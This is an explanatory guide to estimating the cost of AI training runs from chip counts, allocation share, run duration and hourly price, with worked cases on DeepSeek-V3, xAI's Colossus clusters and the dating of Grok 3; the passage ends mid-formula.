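# Estimating the cost of an AI training run from cluster size and run duration

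## How a training run is costed from chips and days

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised processors running for weeks or months. They process an enormous amount of text and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, as they go. Developers seldom publish the cost, so outsiders estimate it for investors, journalists and governments. The simplest estimate multiplies the number of processors by the hours they run and the hourly price of each processor.

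### Terms

The processors are accelerators, which are chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100 GPU or Google's TPU. A cluster is a group of accelerators networked to work on one job. Usage is measured in chip-hours. A chip-hour is one accelerator reserved for one hour, whether or not it does useful work. *Estimation*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives the example of a 128-chip cluster that runs for two days and so uses 256 chip-days. That equals 6,144 chip-hours.

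In pretraining, the long first phase of training, a language model learns to predict text from a broad collection of data, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). Post-training covers the later phases, which shape the model's behaviour and skills. One of them is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Pretraining and post-training together make up the final training run, which produced the released model. Denain and Wu (2026) use the term this way in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. It excludes a great deal, including experiments, failed attempts and models that were never released.

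A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them. Nvidia's H800, the chip in the worked case below, peaks at nearly a thousand trillion FLOP/s in a common number format. Real training falls well short of the peak because chips spend time idle, waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI estimates that large runs achieve around 30–50% of the peak, a fraction called utilization. An idle chip costs as much to reserve as a busy one, so anyone who knows the chip-hours can price a run without knowing its utilization.

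### The formula

The cluster-and-duration method multiplies four numbers:

**cost = chips in the cluster × allocation share × hours × price per chip-hour**

The allocation share is the fraction of the cluster's chip-hours over the period that went to the run. Multiplying the first three factors gives the run's chip-hours, so the formula shortens to price per chip-hour times training chip-hours. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) applies this shorter version to dozens of models.

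Each factor can introduce error. An announced chip count may include chips that are not yet switched on. Clusters often run several jobs at once, so charging one run for the whole cluster overstates its cost. Start and end dates are rarely public, and guessing them from the release date can make the estimated duration weeks too long or too short. The price depends on whether the developer rents or owns the chips. Cottier and colleagues' cost estimates were about twice as high on average when they used cloud rental prices instead of the value that owned hardware loses during a run.

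Since the factors multiply, so do the mistakes. Four inputs that are each 25% too high give an answer 2.4 times the true one.

### A worked case: DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the language model DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek has since replaced it, but it is still an unusually good teaching example because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives nearly every input needed to estimate the cost of the training run. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under American export controls. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

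| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The numbers hang together. DeepSeek gives the cluster as 2,048 chips and the pace of pretraining as 3.7 days per trillion tokens. At that pace 14.8 trillion tokens take just under 55 days, or 2.69 million chip-hours, within about 1% of the reported pretraining figure. Dividing the full 2.788 million chip-hours by 2,048 chips gives 1,361 hours, or about 57 days. (DeepSeek says only that pretraining took less than two months. The 57 days assume that all the chips worked on all three stages.) In the formula:

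2,048 chips × 1 × 1,361 hours × $2 ≈ $5.575 million

The missing amount, about a thousand dollars, is due to rounding. The allocation share is 1 because DeepSeek counted only the hours its cluster spent on this run.

An outsider who knew only that the run used 2,048 chips for about two months would have assumed 60 days and estimated $5.9 million, which is 6% too high. Starting from the company's whole stock of chips would have produced a much larger error. In *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) believed that DeepSeek had access to around 10,000 H800s. Charging all of them to V3 for 57 days gives a cost of $27 million, nearly five times too much. The correct allocation share would have been about 0.2, which the outsider could not have inferred from the chip count alone.

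DeepSeek seems unlikely to have understated its chip-hours, though some people suspected it had. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, the model's size, training data and reported chip-hours imply that the chips ran at about 23% of their peak. That rate is mediocre, whereas understated hours would have implied an implausibly high one. The check relies on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training data, which nobody outside the company can verify.

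### What the $5.576 million leaves out

DeepSeek says in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* that the figure excludes earlier research and "ablation" experiments, trial runs that remove or change one component to see whether it matters. Nobody outside the company knows how much compute that work took. Nathan Lambert, who helps build open language models at the research institute Ai2, guessed in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that pretraining experiments took two to four times the reported compute. At the same $2 an hour, those experiments would have cost another $11 million to $22 million. Lambert's own team fine-tuned about a thousand models before settling on a post-training recipe for one release, and an account of the final run would include only one of them.

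Other estimates of the multiple disagree. Cottier and colleagues put total development compute at 1.2 to 4 times the final run, based mainly on models from 2020 to 2022. For V3, that would mean $7 million to $22 million, including the final run. Denain and Wu compared spending across whole companies and found that final runs made up 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax. Those shares imply a multiple between 4 and 10. Part of the gap arises because company-wide research spending includes basic research and data generation that can't fairly be assigned to any single model. Counting only V3's final run would be a worse mistake than multiplying that run's cost by ten.

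Chip-hours also leave out staff pay. The V3 report has 139 technical authors by Lambert's count, and a year of their pay could easily exceed $10 million, nearly the cost of two V3 runs. Cottier and colleagues closely examined four older models, including GPT-4, and found that research staff accounted for 29–49% of development costs once equity was included. Collecting and cleaning the training data costs money too. Some of V3's data came from another DeepSeek model, and V3's chip-hours don't include the work that went into that model.

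The figure also leaves out the purchase of the cluster. An hourly rate of $2 covers the use of a chip, along with the electricity and networking that cloud companies include in their rates, as the same group explains in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024). At the $30,000 market price Lambert gives for an H100, 2,048 chips would cost $61 million, excluding servers and cables, which is eleven times the cost of the run. The gap was wider for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to acquire, while the electricity and the share of the hardware's value that the run used up cost $40 million.

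DeepSeek also describes the cluster as its own. The $2 is an assumed rental price, so $5.576 million is what the run would have cost someone renting the cluster, and probably nobody paid that amount.

### How the figure was misread

For a month, few people outside the field noticed the number. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons at length before answering. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, erasing roughly $600 billion of market value. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, reported for Fortune that DeepSeek's new model was "developed in just two months for under $6 million", a few percent of what OpenAI's comparable model, o1, had reportedly cost.

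That sentence combines V3's cost with R1's performance, but this error barely changes the total. An updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that 512 H800s ran for about 198 hours to train a preliminary model, R1-Zero, and about 80 hours to train R1 itself, with another 5,000 chip-hours in addition. This adds up to about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Adding V3 brings the total to $5.87 million, still under $6 million. The word "developed" is the larger problem, because two months and $6 million cover only the last step of a much longer project.

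Within days, Patel and colleagues called the headline figure wrong and compared it to treating one line of a parts list as the cost of the whole product. They put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei accepted $6 million as the cost of training one model but objected to comparing it with the billions that American companies spend in total. Amodei is not neutral, since he runs Anthropic, a competitor, and was arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China. But he was right to compare the training costs of individual models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, which makes V3 several times cheaper than a rival from earlier that year, an impressive reduction but far short of a thousandfold.

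The $1.6 billion is an outside estimate for a stock of chips that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it. The two companies used those chips for trading and serving customers as well as for research, so quoting the figure as the "real" cost of V3 overstates that cost, whereas the newspaper understated it.

The correction did not last. When R1's figures appeared in September 2025, CTV News used the smaller number in its headline, *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* included the necessary qualification that this sum came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model.

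### Why outsiders start from the cluster

Developers use this arithmetic themselves. MiniMax reported that the reinforcement learning stage of its M1 model ran on 512 H800s for three weeks, or 258,048 chip-hours, and put the cost at $0.53 million. Outsiders use it mostly because chip counts and run times are what companies choose to reveal.

The main alternative, the FLOP-based method, works out how many operations the training required, divides by the FLOP/s each chip achieved, and prices the resulting chip-hours. It usually needs a utilization figure, the model's parameter count and the size of its training data, and many companies keep the last two secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers annually, lists training data and training compute among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024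 to 40 in 2025.

The same companies can be quite open about their hardware. Lambert observes in Interconnects that "flexing" about computing power is common practice and helps with recruiting, and Patel and colleagues mention that DeepSeek boasted in job advertisements of access to tens of thousands of GPUs with no limits on use. Even developers who release their models for download are selective about the details they publish. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, includes a table of published training details that lists 2.1 million H100 chip-hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss but no number of training tokens. The run's cost can be estimated without the token count, and at $2 per chip-hour it comes to $4.2 million. The table lists 2,016 H800s for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 but neither hours nor tokens, so an estimator would have to find the run's dates elsewhere.

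The introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and 33 trillion training tokens, whereas the introduction to the V3 report had a table of costs. The FLOP-based method is the natural starting point for a model described this way. For the many commercial models whose makers publish neither parameter nor token counts, cluster size may be the only firm figure outsiders have, and it often comes from a company with a reason to make it sound large.

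## How many chips the cluster had

The Colossus clusters in and around Memphis, Tennessee, show most of the ways a chip count can go wrong. Elon Musk's company xAI built them to train its Grok models. Since xAI merged into SpaceX in February 2026, outsiders have been able to check Musk's posts against a securities filing, and both against satellite images.

### Ordered, installed, powered, networked

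An order is weak evidence that a chip is running. In September 2025, Nvidia had set aside chips for the second cluster, Colossus 2, but xAI still had to raise the money for them, according to *xAI's Colossus 2*, a SemiAnalysis report by Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025). Chips also don't always stay with their buyer. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*, reported for Fortune that xAI had taken chips already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company. An investment firm later raised $5.4 billion to buy another batch of chips and lease them to xAI, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, Measured AI's June 2026 profile of the sites. Counting chips by buyer would therefore give too many for Tesla and too few for xAI.

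A cluster can run only as many chips as it can power and cool. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, which tracks the first site over time, puts its capacity in July 2025 at 276,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same peak performance. By September 17 the estimate had dropped to 209,000. The chips were presumably still there, but xAI was replacing its cooling equipment and had not yet connected a new substation. The estimate returned to 276,000 in November. A cost estimate for a run during that autumn's drop would overstate the running capacity by about a third if it counted all the installed chips.

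Powered chips can work on one job only if the network between them is fast enough. In February 2025, when Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips online, xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000. Its network uses Nvidia's Spectrum-X equipment, which Measured AI says can connect up to 100,000 chips in the standard design or 512,000 in a custom one. Colossus 1 is about 13 kilometres from Colossus 2, so counting both clusters towards a single run requires evidence that xAI linked them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained large models on chips spread over several campuses. For such runs, a count for one campus would be too low.

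The formula calls for chips that were both powered and networked. Most sources give one of the other numbers.

### What companies disclose

Musk announced on September 2, 2024, that xAI had brought 100,000 H100s online that weekend, 122 days after starting work. He added that the cluster would double to 200,000 chips "in a few months", with 50,000 of the newer H200s. It reached that size by February 17, 2025. The forecast was good for a company announcement, but a reader who took 200,000 as the cluster's size in September would have been five months early.

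Many companies give vaguer chip counts. Pilz and colleagues quote Amazon advertising clusters of "more than 4,000" chips and another cloud company offering "thousands", and they had to guess the numbers in such cases. In their experience, the first public report of a cluster usually comes a few weeks to a few months after it starts working, but some owners announce clusters that are not yet available.

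Securities filings deserve more trust because a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors. Before its June 2026 share sale, SpaceX reported that the first part of Colossus 2 had about 110,000 GB200 chips drawing about 210 megawatts, and the second part had 110,000 GB300s drawing 220 megawatts. A planned expansion would add at least 220,000 more GB300s and over 400 megawatts. The filing doesn't give the date each batch began work. Epoch AI's record for the site, *Colossus 2*, matches the first batch to satellite images from October 19, 2025, whereas Measured AI has the building coming online in January 2026. Those dates are at least 74 days apart, and in 74 days 110,000 chips supply 195 million chip-hours, seventy times what it took to train DeepSeek-V3.

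The term "GB200" is ambiguous. Strictly, a GB200 is a module containing two B200 GPUs, and Nvidia sells a rack with 36 modules, or 72 GPUs. But Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that people in the industry who write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs. For Colossus 2, dividing SpaceX's 210 megawatts by 110,000 units gives 1.9 kilowatts each. A 72-GPU rack draws roughly 130 kilowatts, which is 1.8 per GPU or about 3.6 per two-GPU module, so the units in the filing must be GPUs.

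### From megawatts to chips

When a company discloses nothing useful, its cooling equipment may give it away. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and modern data centers get rid of it through rows of large fans that are visible from orbit. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, and adds up the total. A small correction for heat from lights and power supplies then gives the IT power, which is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The chip count follows:

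**chips = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × IT overhead)**

Server power per chip covers the chip and its share of the memory, ordinary processors and networking in the same server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers.

On August 22, 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2, enough for roughly 200 megawatts. At 1.81 kilowatts of server power per chip and an overhead of 1.14, each GB200 needs 2.06 kilowatts:

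200,000 kW ÷ 2.06 kW ≈ 97,000 chips

They estimated 110,000, which is the result of the division without the 14% overhead. SpaceX later reported about 110,000 in a filing, so the formula's result of 97,000 was 12% too low. That is quite accurate for an estimate based on counting chillers in a photograph. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, which gives a range of 69,000 to 136,000 chips.

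The worst errors come from misreading the equipment or the megawatts. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious outside fans, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips. A single cluster also has several correct power figures, depending on what is included. The first 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 account for 210 megawatts in the servers and 239 megawatts for all the computing equipment. With cooling and power losses, the whole facility would need about 335 megawatts, using the factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes for companies outside the cloud giants. An estimator who mistook 335 megawatts for the power for computing equipment alone would count 163,000 chips.

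Assuming the wrong chip causes a similar error. The first H100s at Colossus 1 needed 1.39 kilowatts each by Epoch AI's figures, so 239 megawatts would have run 172,000 of them. Using the electricity consumed causes an error in the other direction, because data centers draw only 60–80% of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI.

Power supply is a less precise guide to chip count than cooling. Colossus 1 started up in 2024, but the utility did not energize the new 150-megawatt substation until May 2025, and xAI filled the gap with gas turbines. An estimate based on grid records from the first winter would therefore have missed most of the cluster. Turbines are also hard to count. At the plant that feeds Colossus 2, a lawsuit filed in April 2026 alleged 33 turbines, and the state regulator then confirmed 46. The data company Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. The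 counts differ partly because xAI kept adding turbines.

Promised power is an even looser guide to the number of chips. On November 29, 2026, Musk posted that a new grid connection would bring Colossus 2 almost another gigawatt. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which would supply it, had given neither a size nor a date, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), and its last documented approval was for more than 100 megawatts. A full gigawatt could run about 350,000 more GB200s after allowing for cooling, or it could replace gas turbines and run no additional chips.

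Permits can help estimate a data center's power capacity. Because diesel generators pollute, a data center normally needs an air permit that lists its backup generators, and companies often install enough of these to carry the full load. The largest sites increasingly install less backup capacity, so the permit alone can give too low a figure. Epoch AI compiled six estimates of the power per building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, from various kinds of evidence. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

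### Colossus and Colossus 2, date by date

The table compares company figures with the estimates in Epoch AI's records of the two sites. "H100e" means H100-equivalents, and the megawatts are IT power. The company figures for October 2025 and April 2026 come from SpaceX's filing, but the dates come from Epoch AI.

| Date | Site | Company figure | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2, 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 H100e, 139 MW |
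| Feb 17, 2025 | Colossus 1 | 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s | 200,000 H100e, 278 MW |
| July 22, 2025 | Colossus 1 | the same plus 30,000 GB200s | 276,000 H100e, 340 MW |
| Sept 17, 2025 | Colossus 1 | none | 209,000 H100e, 268 MW |
| Oct 19, 2025 | Colossus 2 | about 110,000 GB200s | 278,000 H100e, 239 MW |
| Nov 7, 2025 | Colossus 1 | none | 276,000 H100e, 340 MW |
| Jan 2026 | Colossus 2 | 550,000 chips, 1 GW | 278,000 H100e, 239 MW |
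| Apr 6, 2026 | Colossus 2 | the first 110,000 plus 110,000 GB300s | 556,000 H100e, 490 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | about 550,000 chips | 1,112,000 H100e, 946 MW |
| Late Nov 2026 | Colossus 2 | none | 1,475,000 H100e, 1,246 MW |

In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, a scale based on 550,000 chips, but Epoch AI's satellite image showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, as 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* recounts. That much cooling could support at most 170,000 GB200s. A cost estimate based on 550,000 chips would have been more than three times too high, or five times too high if only the first 110,000 chips were working, as Epoch AI's timeline indicates.

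Still, 550,000 was a real plan, and by June xAI's lawyers were giving that number in court for Colossus 2 and a neighbouring building across the Mississippi border combined. Measured AI calls that building Colossus 3, while Epoch AI counts it as part of Colossus 2, so a figure for "Colossus 2" can mean 350,000 chips or 550,000 depending on whether it includes the building. Epoch AI's estimate for June works out to 440,000 chips. Its figure for late November works out to about 584,000, if the newest chips are like the earlier ones.

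Epoch AI's numbers for Colossus 2 are less independent than they look in the table, because Epoch AI got the 239, 490 and 946 megawatts by multiplying SpaceX's own server figures (210, then 430, then 830 in total) by 1.14. It used the images mainly to get the dates and to check that the site could support that many chips. In June the visible cooling could support about 850 megawatts and the generators about 900, both slightly below 946 but well within the method's error.

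SpaceXAI, as the business is now called, planned to add 660,000 chips in 2026 for a total near 1.44 million, according to a September 25 Tom's Hardware article, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026). That implies it started with 780,000, which matches 230,000 at Colossus 1 plus 550,000 at Colossus 2. Two more buildings were due to be added to Colossus 2 by the end of the year, according to *Spam и Gun Range* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian trade report from November 3. By late November, though, Epoch AI's estimates for the two sites totaled only about 814,000 chips. The 1.44 million figure is a forecast, so it isn't suitable for estimating the cost of a model that SpaceXAI has already trained.

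### Clusters that grow during a run

Training can last for months, and a cluster may double in that time. The remedy is to split the run into periods in which the count stayed roughly constant, multiply chips by hours in each, and add the results:

**chip-hours = (chips × hours in period 1) + (chips × hours in period 2) + …**

Suppose a run used all of Colossus 1 for 120 days, starting 80 days before the cluster reached 200,000 chips in February 2025. If the cluster had 100,000 chips until that day, the run used 192 million chip-hours in the first 80 days and another 192 million in the last 40, or 384 million in total. Using the final cluster size for all 120 days would give 576 million, which is 50% too high, while using the starting size would give 288 million, which is 25% too low.

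The sudden doubling is an assumption. Crews install racks gradually, and if the second 100,000 chips had arrived at an even pace over those 80 days, the total would have been 480 million chip-hours. Public records seldom show which total is closer to the truth, so it is better to report both. The developer may also use some of the new chips for other work instead of adding them to the run.

### Clusters with mixed chips

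Different chips rent and sell at different prices, so the estimate for a mixed cluster needs a separate line for each type of chip, with its own count, hours and hourly price. Pilz and colleagues estimate hardware costs similarly, multiplying the number of each type of chip by its price, adding the results, and then adjusting for servers, networking and bulk discounts. They expect the true cost to be within a factor of about three of their estimate 90% of the time.

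H100-equivalents are useful for comparing the performance of clusters, but they don't replace a separate line for each type of chip. Epoch AI calculates them by dividing a site's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which uses a compact number format common in large training runs, by the speed of one H100. Colossus 1's 230,000 chips become 276,000 H100-equivalents because each GB200 counts as about 2.5, and that total can be compared with the total for a Google site full of TPUs. An H200 counts as exactly one, even though Hetzner's article called it roughly twice as powerful, because its advantage over the H100 is in memory, which peak arithmetic speed doesn't measure.

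Cost per chip doesn't rise in proportion to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's capital costs, which include buildings, come to $53,000 per chip for Colossus 1 in September 2024, when it held only H100s, and about $81,000 per chip for Colossus 2 in June 2026. The newer chip therefore costs 1.5 times as much but counts as 2.5 H100s. Multiplying Colossus 2's 1,112,000 H100-equivalents by the older cost per H100 gives $59 billion, while Epoch AI estimates $35.8 billion. Counting each new chip as one H100 gives $23 billion, which is too low.

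These dollar figures are based on Epoch AI's assumption of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power for every chip type, not on market prices. The cost per H100-equivalent therefore falls with newer chips, because they do more arithmetic per watt. Real purchase prices could make the distortion larger or smaller. It is safer to price the cluster from the physical count of each chip type and use H100-equivalents only for performance.

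### What the public datasets cover

Few estimators need to count chillers themselves, because two public datasets already provide many of the estimates they need. To build the older one, Pilz and colleagues searched the web in 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025, used a language model to extract chip counts from the results, and checked the entries by hand. Their dataset covers about 500 AI supercomputers, which they believe hold 10–20% of the world's capacity.

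The dataset covers some chips and companies much better than others. It has 20–37% of all the H100s and H200s that Nvidia had made, but under 4% of Google's TPUs and under 1.5% of the A800s and H800s made for China, which include DeepSeek's chips. Coverage is 43% for Meta and zero for Apple. If the dataset doesn't list a cluster for a company, that is no evidence that the company lacks one.

Epoch AI's data center hub is newer and tracks construction over time. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes 13 American sites with about 15% of the H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. By late November 2026 the hub had 99 sites, and Epoch AI put its coverage on December 3 at 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The hub mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, so the older dataset is better for finding the clusters that trained older models.

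Both datasets need careful reading. One version of Epoch AI's published table includes a row named "TEST for cooling quantities" with the same figures as Google's Omaha site, so summing the column would count Omaha twice. Experts also disagree about the biggest sites. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expected Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

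Matching a cluster to a training run is the harder problem in costing a model. Pilz and colleagues could match about half of the 25 largest known training runs to a cluster in their data. They found official confirmation of the match for only a third.

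## When the run began and ended

After matching a model to a cluster, an estimator needs to know how many hours the run lasted. Developers are often vague about this. Epoch AI notes that some report only "months" of training, and a ten-month run costs five times as much as a two-month run on the same chips.

### What counts as the run

The final training run includes post-training, but for some models leaving it out barely changes the estimate. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took 0.2% of its chip-hours, and turning V3 into R1 added only about 5%. The share is harder to guess for Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) describes reinforcement learning "at an unprecedented scale" but gives no hours for it.

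Post-training may also use fewer chips. DeepSeek trained R1 on a quarter as many chips as V3, so using V3's chip count for that stage would quadruple its estimated cost. Where the dates of each phase are available, multiplying each phase's duration by its own chip count is better than applying one chip count to the whole run.

Sources also differ on which stages of training they count as part of the run. In its database, Epoch AI counts pretraining towards a model's training compute, along with the training of any base model the developer started from. It records fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model) in a separate column. A company's announcement may combine all these stages, so two sources can correctly give different lengths for the same run.

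### Dating Grok 3

Musk and xAI often talked about Grok 3 while they were making it, but their statements leave the length of the training run very uncertain.

The start date of a run is harder to establish than the end date. On July 22, 2024, Musk posted that the Memphis cluster had gone live, with a network that could connect up to 100,000 H100s. Data Center Dynamics (2024) doubted that it was training anything yet. SemiAnalysis put the number of chips at about 32,000, the grid supplied only 8 megawatts (gas generators probably added more), and engineers still had to debug the system. Six weeks later, on September 2, Musk announced that all 100,000 chips were online.

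September 2 is the more natural starting date, but it only marks when a full-size run became possible. xAI could have started weeks later, or it could have started earlier on part of the cluster, since xAI (2024) reports that Colossus was running workloads 19 days after the first servers arrived. The first firm date is December 23, when xAI described Grok 3 as "currently training" in the same funding announcement.

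The end of pretraining is clearer. At Grok 3's launch, xAI said that pretraining had finished in early January (Teslarati, 2025). Before the launch, Musk posted that it was complete and had taken ten times the compute of Grok 2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. Tom's Hardware inferred from the timing that the run had used Colossus, so its article is not independent evidence of when the run began.

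Post-training continued. In a February 13 interview covered by Advisor Perspectives (2025), Musk said he was still "polishing" the model and expected to release it in a week or two. It came out four days later. Even then, xAI called it "still in training", and Musk told viewers of the launch that they might notice improvements "almost every day", according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's xAI Claims Its New Grok 3 AI Is Better*.

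These statements allow several durations. The table takes January 5 as "early January" and charges the run for 100,000 chips throughout.

| Start | End | Days | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 17, 2024 | Jan 5, 2025 (pretraining ends) | 49 | 118 million |
| Sept 2, 2024 | Jan 5, 2025 (pretraining ends) | 125 | 300 million |
| July 22, 2024 | Jan 5, 2025 (pretraining ends) | 167 | 401 million |
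| Sept 2, 2024 | Feb 17, 2025 (release) | 168 | 403 million |
| July 22, 2024 | Feb 17, 2025 (release) | 210 | 504 million |

The November date comes from working out how late xAI could have started, and no announcement supports it. According to *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database, xAI has said that Grok 2 took more compute than GPT-4. Ten times GPT-4's compute is about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's rough estimate, and 100,000 H100s running at 50% of their 16-bit peak would take 49 days to do that much. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could be up to twice as fast. The table's figure for Grok 3 itself is more than twice as high, but Epoch AI based it partly on an assumed training time, so using it to date the run would be circular.

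The longest duration is over four times the shortest, though they are not equally likely. The July start is doubtful, and assuming 100,000 chips from that date adds to the error. If the run used 32,000 chips until September 2 and 100,000 afterwards, the total to January 5 is 332 million chip-hours instead of 401 million. The February rows are correct only if six weeks of post-training kept all 100,000 chips busy, and nothing xAI published shows that. Roughly 50 to 125 days is a defensible range for pretraining alone, which still leaves the cost uncertain by a factor of 2.5. Epoch AI relied largely on xAI's public statements to estimate the resources behind the next model, Grok 4, and described those statements as "often vague".

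All 200,000 chips in xAI's doubled Colossus cluster were available for at most two weeks of pretraining, because on December 23 the company was still promising to double the cluster "soon". xAI said at the launch that the doubling took 92 days, so that period must have started on September 22 or later. Counting the 92 days from September 2 would wrongly put the doubled cluster in place on December 3, in time for the last month of pretraining.

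### A rule for unknown dates

Many models come with no statements at all. For these, Cottier and colleagues (in the 2025 revision of their paper) count back from publication:

**start date = publication date − training time − 60 days**

The 60 days allow for evaluating the model and writing the paper. If the training time is also unknown, they use about 33 days, the median of the known values in their dataset. They then assume the run started about 93 days before publication and ended 60 days before it.

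Both the end-date rule and the default run length are inaccurate for GPT-4. OpenAI published it in mid-March 2023, so the rule puts the end of training in mid-January, about five months after it actually ended in August 2022. Cottier and colleagues knew the real date and used it. Lee (2025) reports in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, about three times the default. That figure is second-hand, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes it to leaked data analysed by SemiAnalysis, which indicated that the run used around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips.

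For Grok 3, the rule places the end of training on December 19, 2024, about two weeks early. That is close for a rule of thumb, but 33 days is again too short.

The 60-day allowance is a compromise between companies that release a model within weeks and those that hold it for months. Epoch AI has since used a slightly longer gap to compare companies' entire research budgets with their final runs. It matched each period's spending to the models released one quarter later, though even that gap would have been too short for GPT-4.

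### Wrong length and wrong date

The two mistakes about GPT-4 affect its estimated cost very differently. In the formula, cost is proportional to duration, so a run a third as long costs a third as much. With 25,000 chips, a 33-day run uses 20 million chip-hours and a 95-day run uses 57 million. Using the default length of 33 days would cut Cottier and colleagues' $40 million estimate to about $14 million.

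Getting a run's date wrong doesn't change the estimated chip-hours if the length is right and the cluster size stays the same. It changes only the cost per chip-hour, because hardware loses value as better chips come out. Cottier and colleagues assume a loss of about 28% a year, or 13% over five months. Dating GPT-4 five months too late would therefore lower its estimated cost by around $5 million.

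The paper uses the 33 days only to find a start date, where an error matters little. An outsider who uses it as the duration in the cluster-and-duration method makes a more serious mistake, because the estimated cost is proportional to the duration.

Cottier and colleagues tested how much the dates matter by shifting both when developers received their GPUs and when they started training. If developers received GPUs as soon as these went on sale, 90 days earlier than the paper normally assumes, and started training 15 days later than assumed, the chips were older when training began and costs fell by 4% on average. If developers received GPUs 90 days later than assumed and started training 60 days earlier, costs rose by 10% on average. Based on the depreciation rate alone, costs would fall by 9% in the first case and rise by 14% in the second. The average changes are probably smaller because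 the shifts did not affect every model. Some had known start dates, and the delivery delay applied only to GPUs.

The test supports the paper's conclusion that its results don't depend much on dating, but it moved the start date by at most 60 days, much less than the error for GPT-4. It also moved both dates at once, so it can't isolate the effect of either.

To find the right rental price, the paper uses a separate rule. It estimates when the developer obtained the hardware by subtracting the training time and two months from the publication date. This time the two months are for preparation before the run. This gives almost the same date as the first rule does for the start of training, so the two rules agree only if preparation took no time. The conflict makes little difference because the paper had only 90 rental prices for 2015 to 2023, and they were stable enough that a shift of a few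 weeks seldom mattered.

A growing cluster is the exception, because then the date affects the chip count as well.

### How long frontier runs last

A default based on recent large models would be better than 33 days, which is Cottier and colleagues' median for models published between late 2015 and the end of 2023, many of them far below the frontier. Epoch AI studied 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest by training compute at release, and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

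That growth can't continue indefinitely, for an economic reason. A developer who starts later can use better algorithms and better chips, so a very long run loses to a shorter one that starts later and finishes on the same day. Suppose that the developer must finish on a fixed date and is stuck with the methods and hardware of the day the run starts. If progress makes each dollar of computing more useful at a continuous rate *g*, a run of length *T* achieves an amount of useful training proportional to

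***T* × e^(−*gT*)**

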